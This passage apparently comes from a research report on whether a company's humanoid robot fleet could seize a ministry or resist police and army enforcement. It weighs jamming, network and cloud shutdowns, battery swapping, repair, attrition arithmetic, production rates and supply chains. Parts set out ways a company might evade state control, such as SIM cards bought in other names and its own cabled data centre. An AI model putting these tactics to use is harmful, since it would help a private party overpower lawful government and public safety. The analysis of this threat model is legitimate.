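The price of fibre-optic cable would hardly matter inside a building, since 200 metres costs $10 at a rate of $2,500 for 50 kilometres. Soldiers told Molloy that fibre-guided drones can fly down corridors and stairwells into basements, where a radio-controlled drone loses its signal. But a drone usually makes this trip once, whereas a humanoid searching offices would double back, close doors on its own cable and step on other robots' cables. A guard could also cut the cable with scissors. Cable makes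 much more sense in the company's own factory, where it could run through walls and ceilings to short-range transmitters in every room. Police outside would find it hard to jam these transmitters, which is another reason resisting enforcement is easier than seizing someone else's building.

### From three minutes to three days

A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers ZIR's 3 kilometres in three minutes. Three days without a connection is 1,440 times as long. The drone also flies in open air and has a single task, which a person has just given it. A humanoid robot cut off from its network inside a ministry would have to deal with locked doors, people who argue with it, fallen robots and a draining battery, and would have to determine on its own when its task was finished.

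Failures also matter less with exploding drones. If one in four misses, the unit sends another. But a robot that makes a bad decision on the first day is still there on the second, and may be blocking stairs that the others need.

CSIS noted in 2025 that Ukrainian companies had not yet tackled autonomous navigation for ground vehicles in practice, so even the country with the most experience had started with the easier problem. Molloy repeats the army cliché that a drone cannot hold ground, because a person, vehicle or robot has to physically occupy it. Ukraine has shown convincingly that cheap machines can finish an attack under jamming, but it offers much less evidence on whether they can take a building and stay there.

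The war in Ukraine also shows how quickly a fixed design goes out of date. One of Molloy's interviewees said the technology changes every week. A fleet that could not receive updates would have to keep fighting with the software it started with, while the opposing army studied how it behaved. If soldiers discovered that the robots always stopped for a certain kind of obstacle, the company might have no quick way to fix the flaw.

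### Civilian robots that lose their connection

Civilian robots are usually designed to stop somewhere safe when something goes wrong. Consumer drones that lose contact with their controller commonly land or fly back to where they took off. In August 2023, about ten robotaxis belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic. Cruise said a music festival elsewhere in the city had overloaded the mobile network and kept its staff from connecting to the cars.

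A modern robotaxi is driven by computers inside the car, so it can steer and brake without a connection. It can still get stuck if it asks a remote agent for advice and the request doesn't get through. This would look much like what happened during the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's cars waited for agents who were too busy to answer.

Some robot models already run without a network. Figure said in February 2025 that its Helix model ran entirely on chips inside its humanoid. A few months later, Google DeepMind released a version of its Gemini Robotics model that runs on the robot, but recommended its larger model to developers who wanted the best results. This means a humanoid could probably keep its basic skills offline but lose some of its judgement, which is the same compromise drone makers face.

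Other robots have depended completely on a server. In December 2024 the maker of Moxie, an $800 companion robot for children, announced that it was closing. Although the hardware was intact, the company warned parents that the robot would stop working, because its conversation came from a model in the cloud.

Drones that fly well in ordinary conditions can fail on a battlefield, as Skydio, a Californian drone maker, found in Ukraine. Its drones steer by camera and were unusually good at avoiding trees. But the company had built its X2 to US Army specifications from a time when few people expected jamming, and the drone used fixed frequencies. *Can America make drones*, by Bennett and Vance, reports that Skydio shipped thousands of X2s to Ukraine and that many proved defenceless against jamming. Their successor, the X10D, did better in tests in March 2024. It coped with radio jamming, GPS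 jamming and GPS spoofing one at a time, but failed when testers combined them.

Skydio's staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine to learn what had gone wrong. A company preparing to face its own government could hardly learn that way. It could rehearse losing a network by switching off its own, with little expense or risk. Practising against a jammer is harder because American law forbids private companies to operate one, so the company would have to practise in a shielded room or abroad. An army could still use a combination of signals that the company had not tried.

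Changing what a robot does when it loses contact may take only a software update, but the company would have to send it before the state cut the connection. The owner would also give up an easy way to halt the robot, which may then continue after he has changed his mind, made a deal or learned that it is in the wrong building.

### Orders to networks and cloud providers

Governments can often get a network's owner to disconnect a fleet, which is cheaper and more precise than jamming it. SpaceX blocked Russian users of Starlink in Ukraine on 1 February 2026. According to *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), the block soon made it harder for Russia to hit Ukrainian supplies at long range. Lee told the Kyiv Independent that the loss was game changing. According to The Strategist, the Australian Strategic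 Policy Institute's magazine, Russia then relied more on mesh networks, in which drones relay signals to one another. ISW did not expect the block to stop the Russian campaign closer to the front.

Ukraine had a similar shock in October 2026. It uses Starshield, the military version of Starlink, to control interceptor and strike drones. In the middle of the month, the service began to fail for drones flying faster than about 160 kilometres per hour, although nobody had jammed it. Ukraine reported that drones were stopping in mid-flight and falling, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine*. Two soldiers told Cook (2026), in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, that the limit was still in place a month later. Some of Ukraine's most-used drones could fly at only half their former speed, and its interceptors could no longer keep up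 with Russia's jet-powered drones.

Who imposed the limit remains in dispute. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reported that SpaceX had acted without warning at the White House's request. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, denied giving any such order and said the provider could make these decisions under its terms of service, according to h.ua's Ukrainian news report *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті* (2026). Musk said the decision was up to the US government. By November, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky, SpaceX was denying any restrictions and blaming a technical problem.

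The episode supports opposite conclusions about corporate fleets. A fleet that depends on someone else's network can lose much of its value overnight, and its owner may not find out who was responsible. But in this case a company owned the network and an army was harmed. Musk runs both SpaceX and Tesla. A government that wanted to disconnect a fleet whose owner also controlled the satellites would have to enforce the order against that owner.

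The state can control mobile networks more dependably, because carriers need licences and have offices that the police can visit. A carrier could block the SIM cards registered to the company without affecting other customers, but the company could prepare by buying cards in other names. Molloy reports that a growing number of drones over Ukraine carry Ukrainian SIM cards and receive commands through Ukraine's own mobile networks. To stop such machines, a government might have to shut down mobile service for everyone in the area. Russia has restricted mobile internet in response to drone attacks, and the Kyiv Independent reports that this inconvenienced ordinary Russians with no apparent effect on the drones.

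A wide shutdown or heavy jamming in a capital would also hurt the government. Police officers, ambulance crews and ministers use mobile phones, and in a coup the government would need to tell the army and the public that it was still in charge. Local jamming around one building would do less damage. The government would also have to act within hours, and the official who normally signs shutdown orders to the carriers might work in the ministry the robots had just entered.

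Courts can also order cloud providers to cut off a fleet, so a company might keep its own small data centre inside the factory, connected by cable. The state would then have to seize the building or cut off its electricity. Generators might keep the servers running for a few days, but the same fuel would also have to charge 100,000 robots.

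## Charging and repair without people

A besieged company with enough fuel could keep its chargers running, but it would still need someone or something to repair broken robots. Today, a person usually does this. In September 2026, the Japanese company GMO unveiled a "humanoid ambulance", a van that takes an engineer to humanoids that have broken down (Ghoshal, 2026, *Japan's first robot ambulance works the 9-1-1 lines for humanoids*).

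To test whether a fleet has crossed the self-charging and self-repair threshold, an outsider could lock its technicians out for 30 days, leave the usual stock of parts in the storeroom, and check whether 80 per cent of the robots still did a full day's work at the end. Keeping the robots going takes four steps, in rising order of difficulty:

1. Recharging or swapping batteries.
2. Replacing modules: taking off a whole broken arm, leg or hand and fitting another.
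3. Diagnosing and mending faults: working out why a robot fails and fixing the cause, such as a loose cable inside a leg.
4. Making spare parts: producing the motors, gears, circuit boards and batteries that repairs use up.

Companies advertise humanoids that swap their own batteries. Laboratory robots have replaced modules, and one has completed part of a diagnosis. Nobody seems to have shown humanoids making the parts for their own repairs.

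Closure is the share of the parts and labour needed to maintain or copy a fleet that the fleet itself can supply. For repairs, it is easiest to measure as the share of breakdowns the fleet can fix with its own robots and parts. At 90 per cent closure, only one breakdown in ten removes a robot for good. Apart from the time robots spend in the workshop, the fleet then shrinks at the same rate as one that repairs nothing but whose robots break down a tenth as often.

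### Batteries

In July 2025 UBTECH, a robot maker in Shenzhen, announced that its Walker S2 humanoid could change its own battery without switching off. EyeShenzhen's *Walker S2 swaps its own battery without powering down* (2025) reported this as a world first. The robot has two batteries and can run on one while it replaces the other. UBTECH says the swap takes no more than three minutes. The robot needs a swap station stocked with charged batteries.

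Boston Dynamics (2026) gives similar figures for the product version of its Atlas humanoid. The battery lasts four hours, or two with heavy lifting, and takes an hour and a half to charge from flat. The robot swaps its own battery in three minutes. WBUR (2026) reported that in the first public demonstration of Atlas, in January 2026, the robot walked around a stage for several minutes while an engineer piloted it remotely, so the demonstration did not test these figures.

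Better evidence comes from the American company Figure AI, which livestreamed three of its Figure 03 humanoids taking turns sorting packages for 200 hours in May 2026. When one robot's battery ran low, another took over while the first went to a wireless charger, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. A battery lasts about four hours, so the robots must have swapped around 50 times. Humanoids can evidently keep themselves charged at a site their owner has equipped for it.

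A robot with Atlas's battery life and charging time would work 73 per cent of the time if it stopped to charge, and almost 99 per cent if it swapped batteries. But a station that needs three minutes per swap can serve at most 80 robots. The example fleet would need 1,250 stations, with about 37,500 spare batteries on charge at any moment. Heavy lifting would double the number of stations and spare batteries needed.

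A company could install charging and repair equipment in its own plant, but robots occupying a ministry would have to bring batteries or charge there. Atlas charges from an ordinary 110-volt supply, so robots like it might be able to use the building's sockets until someone cut the power.

A robot that empties a 3-kilowatt-hour battery in four hours draws 750 watts on average, so a fleet of 100,000 would draw 75 megawatts. Diesel generators that produced 3.5 kilowatt-hours per litre would burn about half a million litres a day to supply the fleet, or roughly 15 road tankers' worth. Police could stop the tankers at the gate, so a besieged company would probably switch most of its robots off until it needed them.

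### How fast breakdowns shrink a fleet

Robots that charge themselves still break down. Availability, the share of a fleet in working order at a given moment, depends on how often robots fail and how long repairs take:

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean repair time)

If each robot fails once every 500 hours of work and is then out of action for 24 hours, including the wait for a technician, it is available 95.4 per cent of the time (500 ÷ 524). Both inputs are invented, but the result is not absurd. According to estimates in an article in The Robot Report, factories lose 2.5 per cent of a robot cell's time to robot problems, and the robot has broken in a quarter of those cases. Those are conventional industrial robots, which should be easier to keep running than walking robots.

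At 95.4 per cent availability, about 4,600 of the 100,000 robots are out of action at any moment, and another 190 fail every hour. If each repair takes a technician three hours of actual work, the company needs about 570 technicians on duty and 2,400 on the payroll.

Now suppose the technicians leave and nothing replaces them. If a working robot is equally likely to fail in any hour, whatever its age, and the fleet works around the clock, the number still working after t hours is

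100,000 × e^(−t ÷ m)

where m is the mean time between failures. The table compares 500 hours with an equally invented 5,000 hours. It also gives the number of spare robots the company would need to keep all 100,000 places filled.

| Time without repair | Still working (m = 500) | Spares needed (m = 500) | Still working (m = 5,000) | Spares needed (m = 5,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 95,300 | 4,800 | 99,500 | 480 |
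| 3 days | 86,600 | 14,400 | 98,600 | 1,440 |
| 7 days | 71,500 | 33,600 | 96,700 | 3,360 |
| 30 days | 23,700 | 144,000 | 86,600 | 14,400 |

If its robots fail on average once every 500 hours, the fleet loses about 4.7 per cent of its working robots a day, nearly as many as it would lose to an army that destroyed 5 per cent a day.

A walkout by technicians nevertheless restrains their employer only slowly. Even at the lower reliability, seven in ten robots are still working a week later. A walkout by remote operators acts faster, because the robots that depend on them stop the next time they get stuck.

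The constant failure rate is the weakest part of this model. Machines often fail more when they are new and when their parts wear out, and robots built in the same factory in the same month and used for the same work would tend to wear out together. The fleet might therefore hold up better than the table suggests for a while, then collapse.

### How long humanoids last in practice

Agility Robotics, which makes the Digit humanoid, has already met a fault of this kind. Its chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told Understanding AI that after a while in the field, a few robots began to fall over when they crouched, but worked normally once they stood up again. A circuit board in the leg had flexed over time until crouching disconnected a cable, which straightening the leg pushed back in. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps, so a short test would have missed it. In a fleet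 of identical robots that had all walked about as far, thousands could start falling in the same week.

Heat stops some robots much sooner. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built a system for controlling a humanoid's whole body remotely, and found that the motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use, especially when the robot crouched. Overheating is also a major problem for the G1, a cheap and very common humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. Reyk Knuhtsen, who leads robotics research at the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, said in July 2026 that a G1 could previously carry a box weighing a couple of kilograms for five minutes at most, and then had to rest for 30 minutes to an hour. After design changes, it can work for 5 to 15 minutes and then needs 10 minutes' rest.

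The availability formula applies to rest as well as repair. On Knuhtsen's figures, a Unitree G1 could once carry boxes for 8 to 14 per cent of the time and can now do so for 33 to 60 per cent. A company with 100,000 of them would have at most 60,000 carrying boxes at once. Understanding AI says it is unclear whether other makers' robots have the same problem, since Unitree saves money on components.

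Breakdown figures are harder to find. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) notes that no manufacturer has published multi-year data on wear, because no humanoid has been in continuous service for several years. It also lists mean hours between unplanned interventions among the numbers companies don't like to volunteer.

One of the best-documented deployments took place at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where Figure AI's previous model loaded sheet metal in ten-hour weekday shifts. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time. The forearm failed most often, and in the next model Figure redesigned the wrist electronics to remove a circuit board and some moving cables. Figure calls the hardware failures "minimal" but gives no count.

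The company had also aimed for zero human interventions per shift and more than 99 per cent correct placement. Assembly Magazine notes that the company did not share data on how well the robots met these goals, but Humanoid Guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* presents the accuracy target as a result. A month of work around the clock is 720 hours, more than half the hours Figure logged at BMW.

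Agility has much more experience to draw on. Digit has worked for more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, according to The Robot Report. Interesting Engineering estimates that about 75 Digits are in service, or roughly 870 hours each. Agility would have seen about 130 breakdowns if the robots averaged 500 hours between failures and about 13 if they averaged 5,000, so it presumably knows which figure is closer.

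Agility has a good reason to reduce breakdowns of its Digit robot, because it pays for the repairs. According to the investment firm Dynamo Ventures, Agility rents Digit out for $8,500 a month with maintenance included and assumes that each robot will last five years.

Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, reported no failures during the company's 200-hour livestream, which seems like strong evidence of reliability. The roboticist Ayanna Howard was also impressed that the robots seemed to run for so long without failing, but Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* quotes her saying they still looked more like a "science project" than a system ready for real logistics.

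But the three robots took turns. They sorted 249,560 packages, and in a separate contest with an intern a Figure robot had averaged 2.83 seconds per package. At that pace, the whole run amounts to about 196 hours of sorting in total, or some 65 hours per robot. If such robots failed every 500 hours on average, the chance of no failures in 200 working hours would be 67 per cent. With an average of 5,000 hours between failures, the chance would be 96 per cent, and with 67 hours it would be only 5 per cent. The livestream therefore makes a very low average time between failures unlikely, but it hardly helps to distinguish 500 hours from 5,000.

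In a larger factory trial in China, eight robots from Agibot worked around the clock from 23 to 28 June 2026 on a tablet computer production line in Nanchang, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing*, apparently describing the same trial, reports 140 continuous hours and a success rate of 99.9 per cent. If all eight robots ran throughout, they worked 1,120 hours between them. The success rate is presumably the share of tasks completed, so it doesn't measure how often the robots needed repair.

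### Robots that repair robots

How hard a module is to replace depends as much on the robot's design as on the repairer's skill. Boston Dynamics says that all of Atlas's limbs can be removed and reattached in the field in under five minutes. It offers training for customers' maintenance teams, so it evidently expects people to do the work, but a design that lets a person change a leg that quickly should also make the job easier for a robot. New Atlas' *AI-powered robots can now autonomously repair other bots* reported that in 2024 a pair of robot arms from a project called Aloha Unleashed autonomously replaced another robot's gripper, a much easier task than lifting the leg off a 90-kilogram humanoid.

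A fleet cut off from its suppliers could gain a great deal from this skill, because its broken robots would be full of working parts. Suppose each robot consists of five modules that fail equally often, and that one failed module stops the whole robot. If a robot fails every 500 hours on average, each module lasts an average of 2,500 hours. If the fleet could strip its broken robots and rebuild complete ones without delay, using no new parts, about 75,000 of its 100,000 robots would still be working after 30 days, compared with 23,700 without repair.

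The gain depends on different parts failing in different robots. If half of all failures were in one kind of module, such as a weak forearm, the fleet would run out of forearms first, and only about 48,700 robots would be left. Labour would be a smaller problem. About 200 robots would fail every hour at the start. If a robot mechanic needed 50 minutes to repair each one, ten times as long as Boston Dynamics allows, about 170 mechanics could keep up. Other robots would have to carry the broken ones to the workshop.

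Swapping modules does not fix a design flaw. A new leg would have got one of Agility's robots walking again, but if the new leg had the same kind of board, it would eventually have failed in the same way. Someone had to work out why the robot fell when it crouched but was fine when it stood up.

Robots have made only a small start on this kind of diagnosis. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany, a robot that takes broken machines apart can notice when its plan is wrong and choose another, according to eWeek's *KIT Robot Adapts Mid-Task to Disassemble Broken Machines*. This helps because damaged machines no longer match their drawings. But the robot only has to take the machine apart. The researcher Jan Baumgärtner says the longer-term goal is to make repair cheaper than replacement, but the work does not yet include any commercial deployment or cost per device.

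A robot might also keep working without a repair. DARCON, a control system inspired by stick insects, lets legged robots adapt on their own to the loss of a limb, according to Robotics Center (2026). A stick insect has six legs, though, and a humanoid that loses one of its two would be far less able to compensate, while one that loses an arm could still use the other.

In the most ambitious demonstration, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues at Columbia University built robots that can absorb parts from their surroundings or from other robots (*Robot Metabolism*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They required that a robot grow by itself or with help only from robots made of the same components, and that it receive nothing from outside except energy and more of those components.

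The component is a bar called a Truss Link, which Columbia Engineering likens to the magnetic construction toy Geomag. It has a magnet at each end and extends from 28 to 43 centimetres. Six bars can form a tetrahedron that crawls as the bars change length, and a seventh serves as a walking stick.

To test self-repair, the researchers simulated a flat battery in the walking stick. The robot latched on to a fresh bar lying nearby. The dead bar then contracted, which released its magnets, and rolled away down the slope. The tetrahedron toppled over twice to get into position, picked up the fresh bar and swung it inside itself. It was moving again after about six minutes.

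The demonstration had several limits. A person controlled the bars from a keyboard, and the robot needed the slope to pick up the replacement bar, which came ready-made and contained more than $200 of materials. Some other tests took many attempts. In one, a finished robot lifted flat parts so they could form a new tetrahedron. This worked in three of ten attempts, after the researchers had spent dozens of trials adjusting the set-up.

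Still, the design shows why humanoids are so hard to maintain. Any Truss Link can replace any other, so the robot never has to find the right part. Tesla's Optimus has 10,000 unique parts, according to a figure Humanoid Guide attributes to Musk. Wyder and colleagues argue that copying humans and animals is ultimately limiting, and that robots that maintain themselves will need a small set of simple modules. A company that wanted a self-sufficient fleet could partly adopt this approach, for example by using the same motor in every joint.

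### Spare robots instead of repair

A company could avoid most of these difficulties by stockpiling robots, depending on how many it needs at once. Suppose a company with 100,000 robots sends 5,000 to hold a ministry and keeps the rest in reserve. If each robot runs for an average of 500 hours between failures, ten break down every hour, or 7,200 in a month. The reserve could replace them for more than a year, so self-repair hardly matters for an operation of that size.

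Keeping the whole fleet at work would take 144,000 spare robots a month, which would cost $7.2 billion at VerWey's lowest price of $50,000 each. With 5,000 hours between failures, the fleet would need only 14,400 spares a month, costing $720 million. Spare limbs would be cheaper than spare robots, but the fleet would have to be able to fit them.

The company would also have to prepare its stockpile before the crisis. eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone* reports that only a little over 80 per cent of new Figure 03 robots pass final inspection, and that each robot goes through more than 80 functional tests, including thousands of squats, before Figure clears it for work. The spares would then have to reach the robots they replace. Police surrounding the ministry could stop the lorries carrying them, and an army could burn down the warehouse.

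A company using robots to resist enforcement would hardly need spare parts or repairs. Robots that only stand in a corridor can switch themselves off, which saves their batteries and motors. A broken robot may be an even better obstacle, since an Atlas weighs 90 kilograms and can't obey an order to move once it stops working.

Battery life would limit a fleet's ability to seize key sites more than breakdowns would. Over a ten-hour night, breakdowns would remove about 2 per cent of the robots at the lower level of reliability, but robots with Atlas's battery life would each need at least two fresh batteries, or four if they were lifting heavy loads. Overheating would also be a serious problem, because robots that had to stop and cool down every 15 minutes could not hold a door against people who kept pushing.

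Over such a short time, robots would also get stuck far more often than they broke. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) reports that Agibot had six humanoids work a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store in November 2026, and four of them finished. Of the other two, one couldn't get around a full rubbish bin and walked out of the shop, and one couldn't stock the shelves. A mechanic couldn't have helped either of them. A fleet whose software coped better than this could therefore still help bring down a government in its first few days of use, even if it would wear out within a month.

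The longer the fighting lasts, the more robots a fleet loses to wear. If an army destroyed 2 per cent of the working robots a day and the rest failed on average once every 500 hours, about 12,900 of the company's 100,000 robots would be left after 30 days without repair. If the fleet could fix nine in ten of its breakdowns, but none of the battle damage, about 47,000 would be left. The repairs would use up the company's stock of parts, and it would need a working factory to replace them, but the army would probably have shelled the factory by then.

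## Large-scale manufacturing and robots that build robots

A company that loses robots faster than it can repair them has to build new ones. It could build them in a factory like today's car plants, where thousands of people assemble parts that mostly come from other firms. It could also, in principle, have robots do nearly all the work, including making the parts and building the next factory. These are separate thresholds, and a company could cross one many years before the other, though people often refer to both as "robots building robots". Mass manufacture gives a company large numbers of robots but leaves it dependent on workers and suppliers, a dependence that self-copying industry would mostly remove.

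The output a company needs depends on its losses. If an army destroyed 2 per cent of the example fleet a day, the company would have to deliver 2,000 robots a day, or 730,000 a year, to keep 100,000 in the field. At 5 per cent, it would need 5,000 a day, or 1.8 million a year. Tesla's planned line for a million robots a year would build about 2,900 a day. That would cover losses of 2 per cent, but at 5 per cent the fleet would shrink to about 57,000 before output matched losses.

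An outsider could test for mass manufacture by counting the robots that leave the factory in a month and putting a random sample of them to work for another month. A reasonable pass mark would be 60,000 robots, with 95 per cent of the sample still working at the end.

A test for self-copying would be much harder to pass. The tester would supply raw materials and electricity and allow a staff of 50. The factory would have two years to produce a second factory of the same size, which would then have to build a third. Closure, the share of its own components that a factory can make, would have to be close to 100 per cent.

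### How many humanoids companies build

Counts of humanoid robots shipped or produced in 2025 range from about 13,000 to more than 20,000. The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipped, according to *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026). IDC, another research firm, counted about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026). *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026) puts production at more than 20,000.

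Output has grown very quickly since then. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) cites a Smart Analytics Global estimate that about 19,100 humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of 2026, more than 97 per cent of them from Chinese makers. TechNode reports that the same firm counted roughly 5,100 a year earlier. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 for the same six months, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives IDC's figure of nearly 25,000.

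Chinese industry bodies report far more. One claims that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000 humanoid robots in the half-year (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), and another says over 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter, bringing Counterpoint's total for the year to more than 38,000, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. At the third-quarter pace, all the world's makers combined would need about 19 months to build the example fleet.

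The counts differ partly because the firms count different things. Wang's figure covers robots produced, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* covers robots customers have installed. Morgan Stanley's forecasts leave out prototypes, trials before an order and robots that makers use themselves, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

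Definitions can't fully explain the gap, because the two research firms also disagree about the same companies. For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global credits the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, with a combined 14,300 robots, while Counterpoint credits them with at least 16,700. That difference accounts for most of the gap between the research firms' world totals. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) shows that AgiBot quotes the higher figure for itself.

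All the independent firms agree that robot output grew severalfold in a year and that nearly all of it was Chinese. The kind of robots produced matters more than the exact number.

### Small robots and performers

Many of the robots are too small to be of much use in a confrontation. Only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids that IDC credits to AgiBot in 2025 were full-size. UBTECH says it was the only company to deliver more than 1,000 full-size humanoids that year, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*. That conflicts with IDC's figure, so either the two define "full-size" differently or one of them is wrong. Unitree's best-selling G1 is about as tall as a child and weighs around 35 kilograms, so a police officer could switch it off and carry it away.

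Few humanoid robots do ordinary work. Wang estimates that only about 10 per cent of those built in 2025 went into real-world use, which would be some 2,000 machines, mostly in small trials. By IDC's count, entertainment accounted for the largest share of that year's shipments.

Estimates conflict on the uses of humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 per cent of shipments. Counterpoint puts performance, data collection and research at more than 60 per cent, manufacturing at 13 per cent and logistics at 5 per cent. The two are unlikely to both be right unless Smart Analytics Global counts performances in places such as shopping centres as commercial, which it may well do. On Counterpoint's figures, about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in those six months. Theme parks, shops and other public venues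 accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

Chinese makers could probably build more robots if they had more customers. The Shanghai start-up Matrix Robotics told Chan that it could deliver 5,000 humanoids in 2026, but it had about 1,000 orders and had built a few hundred. Chan also reports that China's government warned in 2025 of a possible bubble. A company that wanted a fleet for itself would be its own customer, so it would only need the money. At Morgan Stanley's average price of $46,000 for 2025, 100,000 humanoids would cost $4.6 billion, which is less than several technology companies each spend on data centres in a month.

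### Tesla's Optimus line

Tesla's plans come closest to the example fleet, though its output does not yet. In May 2026, it stopped making two car models and gave their space in Fremont, California, to Optimus. In September, The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported that Tesla had raised production roughly tenfold in recent months. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, reports that production rose from a few dozen robots a week in the spring to several hundred in August. Managers were aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

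On 21 October Musk told investors that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of a production line for a million robots a year. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, quotes him as saying that reaching that rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer". In early December he put large-scale production at around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (EconoTimes, 2026). He did not say how many robots that meant, and Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, points out that Tesla's report gives a dash instead of a figure for the Optimus line's capacity.

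If Tesla has averaged 400 robots a week since the beginning of August, it has built about 7,000. At that rate, the example fleet would take almost five years to build. At 1,000 a week it would take just under two years, and at the full rate it would take five weeks. How soon Tesla could build the fleet therefore depends mostly on whether it can get from hundreds of robots a week to thousands.

The robots are not ready. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that the version Tesla is building now isn't the one it plans to sell, and that the robots working in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. The article also describes fragile hands, parts that don't line up on the assembly line and suppliers who can't maintain quality at volume. It reports that in October Musk listed making sure a robot doesn't wear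 out after a month of use among the unsolved problems. If robots did wear out that fast, a line building 20,000 a week could never keep more than about 87,000 in service, even in peacetime.

Most Optimus robots stay inside Tesla for testing, training and data collection. Shipment counts may therefore omit them, but robots that a company builds and keeps are the ones that make up a corporate fleet. Tesla also plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. A government that tracked only sales could overlook a private fleet of that size, even though the company had announced it and had a good reason to own it.

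### Parts, and who can withhold them

A car maker can buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from firms that already make them. On its second-quarter call with investors, Tesla (2026) said that no such supply chain existed for its Optimus robot, so it had to create one or make the parts itself. Musk called Optimus the hardest product the company had ever tried to make in volume, because every part is new.

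Hands are Tesla's main difficulty in building robots. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate things and tough enough to survive constant wear, and unlike human skin they don't heal. Nobody yet makes durable robot hands by the million, so no government controls the supply.

The joints need precision screws and gears. A planetary roller screw turns a motor's rotation into a strong push in a straight line, and a strain-wave gear slows a motor down with almost no looseness. Both require very accurate grinding. The established makers are mostly Japanese, German and Swiss, but Chinese firms are catching up. Tesla designs some of its own gears, but one of its engineers told investors in October that those gears still raised reliability concerns.

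Compact electric motors use strong magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for some of these magnets. Musk told investors that month that the requirement had affected Tesla's Optimus robot, and that China wanted an assurance that the magnets would not go to military use, even though Tesla then had hardly any robots that could be converted to such use.

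China also makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries, but humanoids need few of them. At 3 kilowatt-hours each, 100,000 robots need 300 megawatt-hours of batteries, about as much as 4,000 electric cars. Batteries would constrain the company only if it had to keep several spares per robot or build millions of robots.

Chip supply is similar. Tesla already puts an AI computer in every car it makes, well over a million a year, so it could get enough for 100,000 robots by building fewer cars. Musk said in the second-quarter call that Tesla would run short of chips for millions of robots unless it made its own in a planned plant called Terafab. The plant would have to make memory as well as processors, and also do the packaging, which joins finished chips together. Until then, Tesla depends on outside manufacturers, mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

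A company's own government has the most ways to cut these supplies. It can stop imports at the port and get court orders against domestic suppliers. China's government is in an especially strong position because most parts for Chinese robots come from within China. The companies closest to mass manufacturing are therefore among the easiest for their own government to stop. Foreign governments could more easily cut off a Chinese company's advanced chips than its other parts. They can also limit where its robots are sold. TechRepublic reports that recent American rules generally keep new foreign-made models of advanced robots off the US market.

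China could cut off an American firm's supply of magnets, but it might prefer to let the shipments continue if the firm were weakening the US government. American customs officers could still seize the magnets.

Stockpiling would weaken all of these measures for a while. If a humanoid contains 3 kilograms of rare-earth magnets, the magnets for 100,000 robots would weigh 300 tonnes and fit in about 15 lorries, so a company could store years' worth in one warehouse. The parts that foreign governments can most easily withhold are often small, and a careful manufacturer would keep extra stock anyway after what happened in 2025. A supply cut therefore does little to stop a coup that lasts a night. It matters more in sustained fighting, when stocks of bulkier and shorter-lived parts run down.

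A company can also make more of its parts itself. Tesla says it already makes a "tremendous amount" of Optimus in-house because it couldn't buy the parts. For each part it brings in-house, the company depends on employees instead of a supplier, and only automation would let it do without either.

### How industry might copy itself

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes how automation might go that far. They call it a rough note and say they are less confident in its methods than usual. It starts from AI that can do human thinking work cheaply, and divides what follows into three stages:

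1. AI directs human workers. It might watch them through phone cameras, advise each one as they work and reorganise whole factories. Better-performing workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual ones would double it again, which the note rounds to a tenfold increase overall.
2. Robots replace the human workers. No single robot copies itself. A large set of factories makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and collectively they can produce everything in the set.
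3. Machines at a very small scale build things much faster, as bacteria multiply faster than large animals.

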